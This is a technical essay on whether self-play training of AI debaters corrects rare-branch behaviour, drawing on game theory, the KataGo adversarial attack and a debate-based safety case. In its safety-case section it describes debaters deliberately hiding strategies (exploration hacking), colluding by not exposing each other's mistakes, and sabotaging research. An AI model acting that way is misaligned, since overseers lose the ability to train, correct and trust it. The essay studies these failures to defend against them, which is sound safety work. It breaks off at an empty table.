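The difference in the polynomial row comes from the provers' incentives. Cooperating provers might answer one question falsely to earn more on the questions that follow from it. Provers who care only about their own payments have no reason to do this, so the verifier can treat each question as a separate game. The verifier gains the extra power in the exponential row only if its provers care about payment differences as small as one part in 10^30.

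## Does ordinary training correct play in rarely reached branches?

A trained prover can respond only to what happened in its training, whereas a perfectly rational one would respond even to a difference in reward that matters once in 10^30 runs. Debaters usually learn by *self-play*, in which they argue against each other and, after each batch of debates, an algorithm makes the moves that earned high reward more likely. This corrects frequent mistakes, but in a rarely reached branch it may be too slow to matter, and learning from other debates can undo the correction between visits.

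### The signal shrinks with the reach probability

Many self-play methods follow a *policy gradient*, the direction in which small changes to a model's parameters raise its average payoff fastest. In the medicine debate, Bob hears a lie at node L. If play reaches L with probability p, and Bob exposes the lie with probability f and accepts it otherwise, his average payoff at L is 2f − 1. L therefore contributes p × (2f − 1) to his expected payoff for the whole debate.

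Suppose also that a single parameter controls his play at L and nothing else. This parameter is the log-odds of exposing the lie, the logarithm of f / (1 − f). A small increase in the log-odds raises Bob's expected payoff at the rate

2 × p × f × (1 − f).

The factor p, which made Bob's mistakes cheap in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, also makes them slow to correct.

In practice, training estimates the gradient from sampled debates, so Bob's play at L is corrected only when a debate reaches L, though each correction is full-sized. With a learning rate of 0.1, he needs about 133 visits to go from exposing 10% of lies to exposing 90%. That takes about 13,300 debates if one in a hundred reaches L, and 133 million if one in a million does. At the lower rate, a training run of a million debates has a 37% chance of never reaching L.

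The factor f × (1 − f) adds to the delay. If Bob exposes only 1% of lies at the start, he needs about 600 visits to reach 90%, because he seldom tries the reply that works.

Alice's learning has the same weakness. If she lies with probability q, and lying gets a higher reward than honesty, training pushes her towards lying with a strength proportional to q × (1 − q). Once she has almost stopped lying, she therefore gets almost no information about whether lying has started to get the higher reward again.

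### How Bob loses his practice

If Bob's policy were a table with separate parameters for each situation, his play at L would at least stay the same between visits. In a neural network, the same parameters affect many situations, so updates from other debates can change how he would respond to a lie. If no actual lies come up to correct those changes, he may gradually lose the ability to respond well.

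Some invented rates illustrate how this could produce the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared. Each lie that Bob hears closes 1% of the gap between his exposure rate and 100%. Each debate without a lie lowers his exposure rate by 0.01% of its current value.

Suppose Bob exposes 99% of lies and Alice stops lying. After about 14,000 honest debates, he would expose only 25%. At that point lying would give Alice the same expected payoff as honesty, and with further honest debates it would give her a higher one. The average payoffs would not show this change, because she is still honest and he still accepts.

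How soon Alice goes back to lying often depends on how often she still lies by chance. With a learning rate of 0.1, she needs at least 20,000 debates to go from lying once in a thousand debates to lying in half of them. Starting from once in a million, she needs at least 20 million. Training could therefore end long before the lies come back, leaving Alice honest but Bob unable to catch her if she lies.

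If Alice does start lying often, Bob recovers quickly. He needs about 110 lies to go from exposing 25% of lies to exposing 75%, and Alice stops gaining from lying as soon as he is back above 25%.

Small swings of this kind die down in the model. Alice ends up lying in about one debate in 300, which gives Bob just enough practice to expose a quarter of her lies. She gains nothing by changing her strategy, and he loses only 0.005 per debate compared with exposing every lie, so this is a 0.005-Nash equilibrium. A network that updates in large steps might overshoot and keep cycling.

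Rare questions are a bigger problem if nothing Bob learns elsewhere helps him with them. Suppose a question comes up less than once in 300 debates. Even if Alice lied about it every time, Bob would forget faster than he learned, and his rate of exposing her lies would never stay as high as a quarter for long. But Alice also learns slowly on such a question, so she may not discover that lying is rewarded. Her answer then depends mostly on the habits she had before debate training.

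### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, describe a state in which each player responds optimally to beliefs about how the others play. Those beliefs are correct wherever play goes, but they may be wrong in branches it never reaches, because players observe nothing there that would contradict them.

In the medicine debate, Alice might believe that Bob exposes every lie. She then answers honestly and he accepts, so she never sees evidence against her belief, even if he would expose none. A Nash equilibrium requires him to expose at least one lie in four, because honesty must earn Alice at least as much as a lie actually would. In a self-confirming equilibrium, it need only earn her as much as she thinks a lie would. Learning from experience can therefore stop at an equilibrium where Bob would expose fewer lies than a Nash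 equilibrium requires.

Alice still answers honestly in this example. If she lied regularly, play would reach L, Bob would learn to expose the lies, and she would see that they fail. But her honesty now depends on a mistaken belief, which a few experimental lies could correct.

### Why noise can preserve a bad reply

Experiments do not always lead to subgame perfection, though. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, showed this with the Ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers part of a pie and a responder accepts or refuses. Their pie has 40 slices, and the smallest offer is one slice. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the proposer offers one slice and the responder accepts, since one is better than none.

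Gale and colleagues simulated large populations of proposers and responders, with all strategies equally common at the start. Strategies that earned more than their population's average became more common, at a rate proportional to the difference. A small share of each population, the noise, adopted strategies at random, so even very low offers kept occurring.

The final offer depended on how noisy responders were relative to proposers. With proposer noise at 1%, proposers ended up offering 9 slices if responder noise was 10%, 7 if it was 1%, 3 if it was 0.1%, and 1 if it was 0.01%. In these runs, responder noise had to be about a hundredth of proposer noise before play reached the subgame-perfect offer.

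The reason is again that rare events carry little weight. A responder who would refuse a low offer loses only when one is made. If few proposers make low offers, the pressure to stop refusing is weak, and noise keeps adding responders who would refuse. As long as there are enough of these responders, proposers do better by offering more, so low offers stay rare.

Gale and colleagues argue that responders will tend to be the noisier population because they have less at stake near the subgame-perfect equilibrium. When Gale and colleagues let each population's noise rise as its stakes fell, the final offer was 9 slices in all sixteen settings they report. The number depends on their assumptions about the random strategies, and they warn against giving it much weight.

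Their simulations also show that play can look settled when it is still changing. With proposer noise at 10% and responder noise at 0.01%, the share of proposers making each offer stayed constant to five decimal places while most offered 7 slices. Much later, most offered 1 slice. Bob's replies could likewise be changing slowly while the training curve looks flat.

Bob never profits from a weak reply, unlike the responders, whose refusals bring them better offers. Drift can lower the rate at which he exposes lies, but if that rate falls below 25%, Alice gains by lying, and her lies put him under pressure to expose them again. In theory this stops the drift at about 25%, but in practice it does so only if Alice still tries enough lies to discover that the rate has fallen below that level.

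### When experiments do restore good play

Hart (2002), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction*, reached the opposite conclusion about a similar process. He studied finite games that have a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium and let players see every earlier move. A separate population plays at each decision node. In each period, one member of each population may switch to a better move (selection) or, rarely, to a random one (mutation). Hart proved that if mutations are rare enough and populations large enough, nearly everyone plays the subgame-perfect move nearly all the time, even at nodes that are rarely reached.

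Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 Alices, almost all honest, and in each period one of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a random change. Half of these changes produce a liar, so a new liar appears about every 2,000 periods. She keeps lying until her turn to change comes, about 1,000 periods later. At least one liar is therefore present roughly 40% of the time, and the Bobs who meet her have a reason to expose lies.

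When one Alice in 1,000 lies, a Bob who never exposes lies loses only 0.002 per debate on average. In Hart's model, selection depends on whether another move is better, not on how much better it is, so a Bob whose turn comes switches as readily as if he were losing 2 per debate. A policy gradient would move him only a thousandth as far as it would for a loss of 2. The theorem therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary self-play, and Hart lists processes that respond to the size of payoff differences as a subject for further work.

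Large populations also make it easier to reach nodes that need several deviations. Suppose play reaches a node only if both an Alice and a Bob make an unusual move. A Bob who adopts his unusual move loses nothing while play doesn't reach the node where he would make it, so in a large population he can keep it for a very long time. An Alice then only has to adopt hers before he changes back, rather than in the same period.

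Hart assumed that the expected number of mutations per generation doesn't vanish as populations grow. Gorodeisky (2006), in *Evolutionary Stability for Large Populations and Backward Induction*, showed that Hart's result holds without this condition. Two neural networks in self-play still differ greatly from two large populations, because each network has only one current strategy and no older members that might still play an unusual one.

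*Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation* (Jehiel and Samet, 2005) gives another positive result. In its learning procedure, each player values a move by their average payoff in the rounds in which they made it. They usually pick the move with the highest value but sometimes experiment. If all players do this, then with probability 1 play eventually comes close to a subgame-perfect equilibrium and stays there.

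This procedure averages only over rounds that reached the move, so a low reach probability slows learning without shrinking the correction. Nothing overwrites the value between visits. But if a node is reached only after four experiments, each with a 5% probability, collecting a hundred observations takes about 16 million rounds.

The table compares these processes with ordinary self-play.

| Learning process | Correction at a rarely reached node | Between visits | Where play tends to end |
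|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with noise (Gale and colleagues) | Proportional to the average loss | Noise adds bad replies | Often far from subgame perfection |
| Selection with rare mutations (Hart) | Full strength, however small the loss | Mutations add bad replies | Subgame perfection, in large populations |
| Average payoff of each move (Jehiel and Samet) | Full strength at each visit | No change | Near subgame perfection, with no time limit |
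| Policy gradient on a neural network | Proportional to reach | Other updates change the replies | No general guarantee |

A policy gradient thus combines the weak corrections of the first process with another source of drift. Experiments help only if they introduce enough lies to outweigh that drift.

### Can a network learn rare branches from common ones?

All these models treat each node separately. A neural network shares parameters across nodes, which is the best reason to be more optimistic. The shared parameters that can make Bob forget one skill while learning another also let him use a skill in situations he has never met. If he has learned to compare a claim about a common drug with the study behind it, he can probably do the same for a rare drug, so he may never need the 133 separate visits.

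Generalisation helps more when a branch is rare because chance seldom draws the question than when it is rare because Alice seldom lies. If the question is rare, Bob can practise on lies about other questions. But if Alice has stopped lying altogether, he has no new lies to learn from and must rely on what he retains from earlier in training.

The board game Go is a hard test. It is zero-sum, both players see the whole board, and the rules determine the winner exactly, so it avoids most of debate's difficulties. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by self-play and plays far better than any human under normal conditions.

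In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze a copy of KataGo and trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings without playing Go well. In the best-known version of the attack, KataGo builds a ring of connected stones, the attacker surrounds the ring, and KataGo fails to detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the method and beat strong programs without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs that had never played the attacker.

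Self-play had barely penalized KataGo for this weakness. If, say, such a ring decided one self-play game in 10,000, mishandling it every time would lower KataGo's average score by at most 0.0002, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. An opponent who creates the ring on purpose can use the same weakness to beat KataGo in almost every game.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether better training could remove the weakness. The defended programs were a version of KataGo that had practised on hand-made positions of this kind, another that had trained against a series of new attackers, and a program with a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but attackers trained specifically against each program beat it in more than three-quarters of games, and beat one program in about nine in ten. Most of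 the successful attacks again used rings.

The failed defences suggest that rare visits are only part of the explanation. The extra training included many ring positions, but the programs seem to have learned to handle particular examples rather than rings in general. So practice against one way of hiding a false subclaim may not prepare Bob for a slightly different one.

The comparison with debate is limited because the attackers trained against a frozen program, which couldn't adapt as it lost. In debate training Bob adapts too, so if Alice finds a kind of lie that works, he starts learning to expose it. Go still shows how much weakness can remain in positions that self-play doesn't explore. If Bob stops learning after training, he is in the same situation as the frozen KataGo.

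### A test with language models

Debate itself has produced much less evidence. The most direct test so far is Guan and Hou's training of prover-estimator debate, in which Alice splits claims and bets against Bob's probabilities. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Alice and Bob both started as the same small language model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and larger commercial models took the place of the human judge.

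In each round of training, Alice and Bob held three debates on each question in a batch. Guan and Hou then trained Bob to bring his probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. After every fifth round, they also updated Alice by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training lasted up to 100 rounds, so Alice got at most 20 updates.

Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. The error in Bob's probabilities kept fluctuating, and his accuracy stayed near 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her divergence from the original model, a measure of how differently the two would write, stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou conclude that an untrained Alice would probably have done about as well.

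When the test was repeated with models of three billion and eight billion parameters, Bob's errors still fluctuated and Alice's reward stayed near zero. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and Bob gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, although he could see the passage.

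Guan and Hou describe a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. Their experiment can't establish that. The limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and the lack of any measure of hidden flaws. The judge was also unreliable, and the rewards were only weakly related to whether a claim was correct. Any of these problems could have prevented learning even if the protocol had no defect.

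The flat divergence makes the result especially hard to interpret. Because Alice hardly changed, the experiment shows only that this training run didn't get anywhere near an equilibrium, good or bad. If she had changed a lot and learned to exploit Bob, it would have shown that training can lead to a bad equilibrium.

In the theorem's game, Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's, and the judge decides only the last subclaim. Guan and Hou instead trained Bob more directly, showing him the judge's verdict on individual subclaims and rewarding accurate probabilities. He still didn't improve reliably, which suggests that the problem was more basic than the incentives. Testing play in rare branches requires debaters who have already learned to handle the common ones.

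The theorem's tolerance would have been hard to meet even in a successful run of this size. Limiting Alice to 5% wrong answers requires a tolerance of about 0.00016 in a debate two levels deep, like their sample, with rho at 4. Alice's average reward fluctuated by far more than that tolerance between updates.

Simpler debates have given better results. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training language models through self-play to win debates made judges more accurate on a reading task where the debaters could see the text and the judge couldn't. Training also substantially changed the players in the prover-verifier game of Kirchner and colleagues. Language models can therefore learn from such games, but neither result shows how they would respond in branches that training left out.

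### What a safety case would have to show

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need to prove before relying on debate. A *safety case* is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe to use for a particular purpose. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper.

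The argument has four main claims:

- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
- In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
- Further training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
- The agent can't do unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

In a *global* equilibrium, no debater could expect a much better payoff by switching to any other policy, whereas a *local* equilibrium rules out such gains only for small changes to the policy. Buhl and colleagues define the equilibrium over whole policies, which determine how the debaters act in every debate, and not over strategies in individual rounds. Payoffs are therefore averaged over all debates, as in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, so a policy can meet the condition and still reply very badly in rare branches.

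A developer could get evidence of a local equilibrium by checking that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look reasonable. But the developer would see the same thing if Bob had forgotten how to expose lies and Alice hadn't yet noticed. The evidence that training reaches a global equilibrium is weaker still. Buhl and colleagues suggest that training could find one in reasonable time, citing fast algorithms for games small enough to write out as a table, but they acknowledge that debate between language models isn't such a game. They also say they have no good evidence that training won't get stuck in a poor local solution.

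Their main worry is *exploration hacking*, in which a model deliberately avoids strategies that training would reinforce. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument because it doesn't want humans to learn of it. This can look much like ordinary drift, because the training data contain no examples of Bob exposing a type of lie whether he is hiding the ability or has lost it.

Buhl and colleagues therefore require *exploration guarantees*, evidence that the debaters aren't missing large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. Usefully, this doesn't require working out a model's motives. For example, if two debaters collude by not pointing out each other's mistakes, at least one of them is giving up reward. But Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get robust guarantees, and they call this a major gap. Their early ideas include predicting how much reward further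 exploration would bring and looking inside the models for signs of missing training data.

They also suggest freezing Alice and training Bob further to defeat her. If her reward doesn't fall much, she probably wasn't exploration hacking. Again, the difficulty is deciding how large a fall counts as "much". In the 0.01-Nash equilibrium where Alice always lies about the rare medicine question and Bob exposes half of those lies, a retrained Bob could lower her average payoff by only 0.01. If the question came up once in a million debates, he would lower it by one millionth.

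This test also doesn't measure how Bob replies to lies that the frozen Alice never tells. To measure that, a developer would have to freeze Bob and train Alice against him, as the attackers did with KataGo.

The safety case tolerates some mistakes because it assumes a *low-stakes* setting, where a few bad decisions can't cause much damage before the next round of training. Limiting the average error rate may be right for this setting, but the average doesn't determine how errors are spread across runs. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each 12-hour run and 0.1% of its actions are bad. It might make one mistake in every run, or ten mistakes in one run out of ten and none in the rest, or behave perfectly in 999 runs and badly throughout the thousandth. If ten bad actions are enough to sabotage a project, this error rate is compatible with sabotage in one run out of ten.

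Buhl and colleagues add safeguards that make this harder. The debaters assess every action and keep training on the results, and the company uses a paper only if it passes several separate debates. The company also resets the datacentre after each run so that errors can't build up across runs. These measures catch a concentrated attack only if Bob can recognise the bad actions in that run, so they depend on the skill he may have lost.

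Continued training helps with questions that were missing from the original training, since the debaters meet them when users ask them. But Bob gets practice against a new kind of lie only after Alice starts telling it. With the invented learning rates above, about 50 lies would get past him while he improved from exposing 25% of them to exposing 75%. That may be acceptable when each lie does little harm. Buhl and colleagues concede that their argument no longer works when a single lie could be disastrous, because the correction would come too late.

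## Can training be changed so that rare branches are learned, and at what cost?

For games small enough to write out as a tree, several algorithms already find strategies that play well even at rarely reached nodes. These algorithms don't transfer directly to debates between language models, because nobody can list every statement a debater might make. But they show which changes to training help, and some of those changes have a workable equivalent in debate.

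### Solving the game with tiny trembles

A linear program finds the best values for a set of quantities under linear constraints. In a zero-sum game tree, these quantities can be the probabilities with which each player makes each sequence of moves, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium. Farina and Gatti find an extensive-form perfect equilibrium by solving such a program for a perturbed game, in which every action has a probability of at least t.

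The method first calculates a value of t so small that the pattern of the solution (roughly, which actions get more than their forced minimum) stays the same for every smaller value. It then has to solve the program only once, at that t, rather than repeatedly for smaller values. Finally, it keeps the pattern and sets t to zero. The procedure takes time polynomial in the size of the game.

According to Farina and colleagues, t has to be so small that the method needs numbers with n log n bits of precision, where n is the number of move sequences, and it doesn't work in practice. For 10,000 sequences, that is about 130,000 bits. Marchesi and Gatti describe a later method that replaces the single program with a series of ordinary ones. But *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* notes that linear programming stops being practical at around 100 million nodes, even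 for an ordinary Nash equilibrium. A debate with ten moves and 1,000 possible statements at each move is far larger, with 10^30 endings.

### Learning with a floor under every action

Farina and colleagues avoid linear programming by letting two players learn from repeated play. They start from *counterfactual regret minimisation*, a family of algorithms that researchers use to solve large poker games. *Regret* is how much more a player would have earned by acting differently. Their version works like this:

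1. For each action at each information set, the algorithm keeps a running total of regret, which starts at zero.
2. The player gives every action its forced minimum probability and divides the rest in proportion to the totals. If all totals are zero, any permitted mix will do.
3. The algorithm goes through the tree and calculates, for each action, how much more the player would have earned by giving that action all the free probability.
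4. It multiplies this difference by the probability that the opponent's moves lead to the information set, and adds the result to the total. Any total that falls below zero goes back to zero.
5. After many rounds, the algorithm returns the average of all the strategies used.

In the debate about medicines, every action has a minimum probability of 0.05. If Alice lies only 5% of the time, the least the rules allow, and Bob starts by choosing equally among his three replies to a lie, he earns −1/3 on average when she lies. If he exposed the lie 90% of the time, the most the rules allow, he would earn 0.8. His regret is therefore 1.13, which the algorithm multiplies by 0.05 and adds to that reply's total. His regrets for the other two replies are negative, so their totals stay at zero. In the next round, he therefore exposes 90% of lies.

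With a policy gradient, Bob needed about 133 visits to go from 10% to 90%. The difference is that here he divides his probability in proportion to the totals, so multiplying all of them by 0.05, or by one millionth, leaves his probabilities unchanged. He corrects his play at full strength as long as the weight is above zero, and the forced minimum keeps it above zero.

Small weights can still slow a player's learning when the players' behaviour changes during training. A bad reply may build up a large total while play often reaches the node. If the weight later drops from 1 to 0.001, it takes 1,000 similar updates to undo one earlier update.

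The algorithm also must consider every action at every information set it passes, so, unlike a language model, it never has to discover a reply by chance. Its guarantee is for an approximate Nash equilibrium of the perturbed game, with an error that falls as one over the square root of the number of rounds. The t^d factor from trembles therefore still limits what anyone can prove about a deep node.

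*Smoothing Method* applies the same floor to a different algorithm, in which each player responds to a slightly smoothed version of the game and the smoothing gradually shrinks. Its error bound falls faster, in proportion to one over the number of rounds.

### What the floor does in poker

Both papers tested their algorithms on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game. Each player pays one chip, gets a private card and bets. Then a shared card appears and they bet again. A player whose card matches the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. The standard deck has six cards, and the larger version has ten.

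The papers measured a player's worst loss, meaning the most it could gain at any information set by improving all of its moves from that point on. In the ten-card game, the worst losses of two standard algorithms without a floor were about a hundred times as large as those of the perturbed versions. In the six-card game, one of them did just as badly and the other was still more than ten times worse. The largest possible loss is 23 chips according to Farina and colleagues, and 22 according to *Smoothing Method*.

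The minimum probability hardly slowed overall progress towards a Nash equilibrium until the forced mistakes prevented further improvement. The best value was between 0.005 and 0.01. With 0.001, play at rarely reached information sets improved slowly, and with 0.05 or more, the players had to make too many bad moves.

In a game as small as Leduc poker, training can produce good play in rare branches with very little downside. But Leduc's game tree is shallow, with only a few options at each decision.

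### Taking the trembles away again

A fixed floor leaves forced mistakes in the finished strategy. Both 2017 papers suggested lowering the floor over time, which is difficult because lowering it too fast loses the benefit. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò, 2022) presents an iterative algorithm that lowers the floor and provably converges to an exact extensive-form perfect equilibrium. The players' current strategies converge, not just their average over all rounds. This helps with neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their strategies.

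Their algorithm works in phases. In each phase, the players learn a version of the game with a floor on the probability of every action and a small bonus for *entropy*, or spreading probability over several actions. The bonus gives the game a single equilibrium that moves smoothly as the floor falls. Without the bonus, the equilibrium could jump from one phase to the next. Each phase is slightly longer than the last, with a lower floor and a smaller bonus.

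The bonus has to shrink much faster than the floor. If the floor disappears first, the result is the *quantal response equilibrium* that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, in which players choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. A parameter lambda, the inverse of the weight on the bonus, sets how strongly they respond to differences in payoff. Their mistakes resemble trembles and die out as lambda grows, but Bernasconi and colleagues show that the limit may not be a perfect equilibrium. In their example, one player has two moves that differ only if the opponent makes a move that is always inferior. In the perfect equilibrium, the player never chooses the weaker of the two, but in the quantal limit, the player chooses both equally often.

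The same thing happens in the debate about medicines. Suppose Bob chooses among his three replies to a lie at random. He exposes one lie in three, so a lie earns Alice 1/3, which is 1/6 less than honesty. Leaving constants aside, her probability of lying then falls as

e^(−lambda/6).

Bob's payoff for exposing lies is weighted by this probability, so his preference for exposing them, measured in log-odds, is about 2 × lambda × e^(−lambda/6). This is about 0.00001 at a lambda of 100 and zero in the limit. Lies become rare faster than Bob's sensitivity grows, so he ends up choosing at random. Exposing one lie in three is enough for a Nash equilibrium but not for subgame perfection. By a similar calculation, Alice ends up defending only three in four of the true subclaims in an honest answer.

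The remedy is to count the bonus, like the payoff, only when play reaches the decision. Reinforcement learning usually does this already. The reach probability then multiplies both the payoff and the bonus, and cancels out. If each player gets such a bonus with a weight of 1/3, and Alice gets hers only for her choice of answer, she lies about 1.1% of the time and Bob exposes 99.5% of her lies, however rare the question. But the speed of learning still depends on how often lies occur, and lies quickly become rarer as the bonus shrinks. With a weight of 0.1, Alice would lie in one debate in 3.3 million, which gives Bob no useful practice.

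Bernasconi and colleagues tested their algorithm on three small card games, Leduc, Kuhn poker and Goofspiel. Its average loss on arrival, over all information sets, was orders of magnitude lower than that of two standard algorithms. It also did better than versions with a fixed floor of 0.01 or 0.001. It came closer to an ordinary Nash equilibrium than both standard algorithms in Kuhn poker, about as close as the better one in Leduc, and less close than either in Goofspiel. They prove how fast it approaches a Nash equilibrium, but not how fast its strategies approach a perfect equilibrium.

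### Preparing only one side for mistakes

In many applications, only one side is likely to make mistakes, or only one side needs to be ready for them. Farina and Sandholm (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, study games between a perfectly rational "machine" and an opponent who may err. In their *one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium*, the machine accounts for the opponent's trembles but makes none itself. They tested it on benchmark games and on a late stage of a poker match that the program Libratus played against top professionals. They could compute it more efficiently than any earlier refinement, and it tended to do better than a Nash strategy against imperfect opponents.

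In debate, the natural choice is to make Bob the machine. He must then expose every lie, on both the common and the rare question, and training doesn't have to force any bad moves on him. Play also reaches deep nodes more often. If four moves alternate between the players and each forced move has probability 0.05, only Alice's two moves have to be forced, so play reaches her deepest mistakes once in 400 debates instead of once in 160,000. However, Alice gets no practice against Bob's mistakes. Because Bob never challenges a true subclaim, she may still plan to defend only 75% of the true subclaims in an honest answer.

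*Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) limits the trembles to what the opponent has been seen to do, which may save further computation. Bob would then work out a careful reply to a strange claim only when one comes up, perhaps with extra computation during deployment. It helps if he recognises that the claim is unusual and has time to work on it.

An equilibrium refinement also exists for games in which one player commits first, as Alice does in the theory of prover-estimator debate. Computing such an equilibrium is NP-hard in general, but *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Marchesi, Farina and colleagues, 2019) reports approximate solutions for games with thousands of nodes.

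### Trembles in sentences

A language model writes one *token*, or word fragment, at a time. Suppose it chooses from 50,000 tokens, and training forces it to pick one at random 1% of the time. About 63% of 100-token statements would contain at least one randomly chosen token. Nearly all of these statements would be garbled rather than false. The chance that forced tokens alone would spell out a particular 20-token lie is about 10^−134.

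Infinite sets of actions raise a related problem in game theory, for which *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) proposes a definition that covers all possible types of mistake. For debate, the practical answer is to set a minimum probability for each meaningful type of move, such as lying about a subclaim, challenging one, accepting an answer or withdrawing a claim. The training program would first draw a type of move at random and then tell the model to write a statement that carries it out. With four types, each can easily have a minimum probability of 5%.

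An entropy bonus has the same problem. If it rewards variety in tokens, Alice can collect it by rewording honest answers, and Bob hears no more lies than before. To expose Bob to more lies, the bonus would have to reward variety in what Alice claims.

### Debate as one enormous table

Another approach, from *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), treats whole sentences as single moves. It models debate as a game that two players repeat many times, with payoffs in a table that has one row for every possible sentence. Standard learning algorithms need time that grows with the number of rows, which makes them far too slow for language. Chen and colleagues therefore assume an *oracle*, which would be an AI model, that can find the best reply to everything the opponent has played so far.

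An exact oracle isn't enough for efficient learning in general, but one that finds the best reply after random noise has been added to the payoffs is. The average regret per round then shrinks in proportion to

√(ln N / T),

where N is the number of sentences and T the number of rounds. Hazan (2023), in *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, a talk on this work, puts N at around 2^1000. Reducing the average regret to 0.01 would then take about seven million rounds, up to a constant factor.

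In general, the players reach a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared signal may coordinate their moves and neither player gains by ignoring it. In the zero-sum games that usually describe debate, their average strategies reach a Nash equilibrium. After finitely many rounds, this equilibrium is only approximate and losses are averaged over all rounds, so it allows any behavior in a rare branch that an epsilon-Nash equilibrium allows. The table has no branches, since each player makes one move per round. In game trees, correlated equilibria have the same weakness, and Marchesi and Gatti define a trembling-hand version to fix it.

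Assuming access to the oracle also removes the hardest part of debate, because a system that always found the best reply could locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

Chen and colleagues ran a small experiment with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge, on 100 of the easier questions from QuALITY. They added noise to the judge's probabilities shown to the debaters, made the debaters' wording more random, or did both. With both changes, the judge chose the right answer more often than without noise (p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test). This is weak evidence because they tried three versions. The debaters also didn't learn during the experiment, so it doesn't test which equilibrium training would reach. Hazan said in his talk that the algorithm was not yet practical.

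### Starting a debate after the lie

The most direct way to give Bob practice is to start debates at the node where he needs it. This is easy with language models because a transcript records everything both debaters have said. The trainer gives the debaters a transcript in which Alice has already lied, and they finish the debate.

Such restarts don't affect the payoffs in ordinary debates. But they put Bob's reply to the lie on the equilibrium path, so he must expose it in any exact Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game. If a share s of debates are restarts, his average loss in them is at most epsilon / s in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium. With s at 0.1 and epsilon at 0.01, that is 0.1, so he exposes at least 95% of the lies in the restarts on average. If there were many starting positions, he could still ignore the lie in a few of them.

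A simpler version draws rare questions more often. If the rare medicine question came up in half of all training debates, Alice could lie on at most 2.7% of its occurrences in a 0.01-Nash equilibrium, whereas at its natural frequency she could lie every time. The limit for the common question would rise from 1.35% to 2.7%.

Restarts can teach Alice to lie when Bob can't see where the flaw is. Suppose restarts make up 10% of debates, and the first subclaim is false in 60% of them and the second in the other 40%. As with uneven trembles, Alice then lies about the second subclaim just often enough to make both subclaims false equally often, which is in 2% of all debates, or 2.2% of the ordinary ones. She would have no reason to lie if the trainer had made each subclaim false equally often in the restarts.

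### Telling Alice to lie

To plant lies, the trainer tells Alice to give a false answer in some debates and then lets her play to win, as with the sneaky prover of Kirchner and colleagues. Alice chooses where to put the flaw, which removes the problem with the 60% mix. If Bob challenged one subclaim more often, she would put all her planted lies in the other. He therefore has to challenge both equally often, which makes a voluntary lie worth less to her than honesty.

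Planted lies can also keep Bob in practice. With the invented learning rates used earlier for drift, planting lies in 1% of debates would keep his exposure rate at about 50%, twice what he needs to keep Alice honest. Planting them in 10% of debates would keep it at 92%, and keeping it at 99% would require planting them in half.

The drawback is that this trains Alice to deceive, which Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid. A separate model could tell the lies instead, but Bob might then learn to recognise that model's style rather than the lies. The choice of lies matters too. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) discusses a refinement in which players make their mistakes "in a somewhat rational way". A trainer who followed this idea would plant hopeless lies less often than ones that come close to succeeding.

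### Challenging at random

A training program can also challenge a random subclaim in a share c of debates, whatever Bob would have done. This gives Alice regular practice in defending honest answers. Bob gets no extra practice in answering lies, because the challenges don't make Alice lie more often. But they can keep her honest even if he has lost that skill completely.

Suppose Bob accepts everything, and an answer has k subclaims, one of which is false if Alice lies. A lie earns her 1 − 2c/k on average, because a random challenge finds the false subclaim once in k times. An honest answer earns her (1 + c)/2, since she gets 1 whenever she successfully defends it. Honesty is at least as good as lying if

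c ≥ k / (k + 4).

Random challenges in a third of debates are enough when there are two subclaims, but with 90 subclaims they would be needed in 96% of debates, and the judge would have to look something up each time. If the argument is stable and subclaims are chosen using the weights from Li and colleagues, we can replace k, the number of subclaims, with rho in this formula. With rho at 4, challenges would then be needed in only half of debates. Recursion weakens the effect, because a random path has to pick a false subclaim at every level.

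The challenges must continue after training to keep deterring lies, but Bob can retain what he learned from restarts and planted lies, at least for a while.

The next table compares the methods for the hardest case in the example, where Bob hears a lie on the rare question. It uses the 133 visits that a policy gradient needed, and assumes that Alice otherwise lies in 1% of debates. The rows with planted lies count only the planted ones.

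| Change to training | How often Bob hears a lie on the rare question | Debates needed for 133 visits | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
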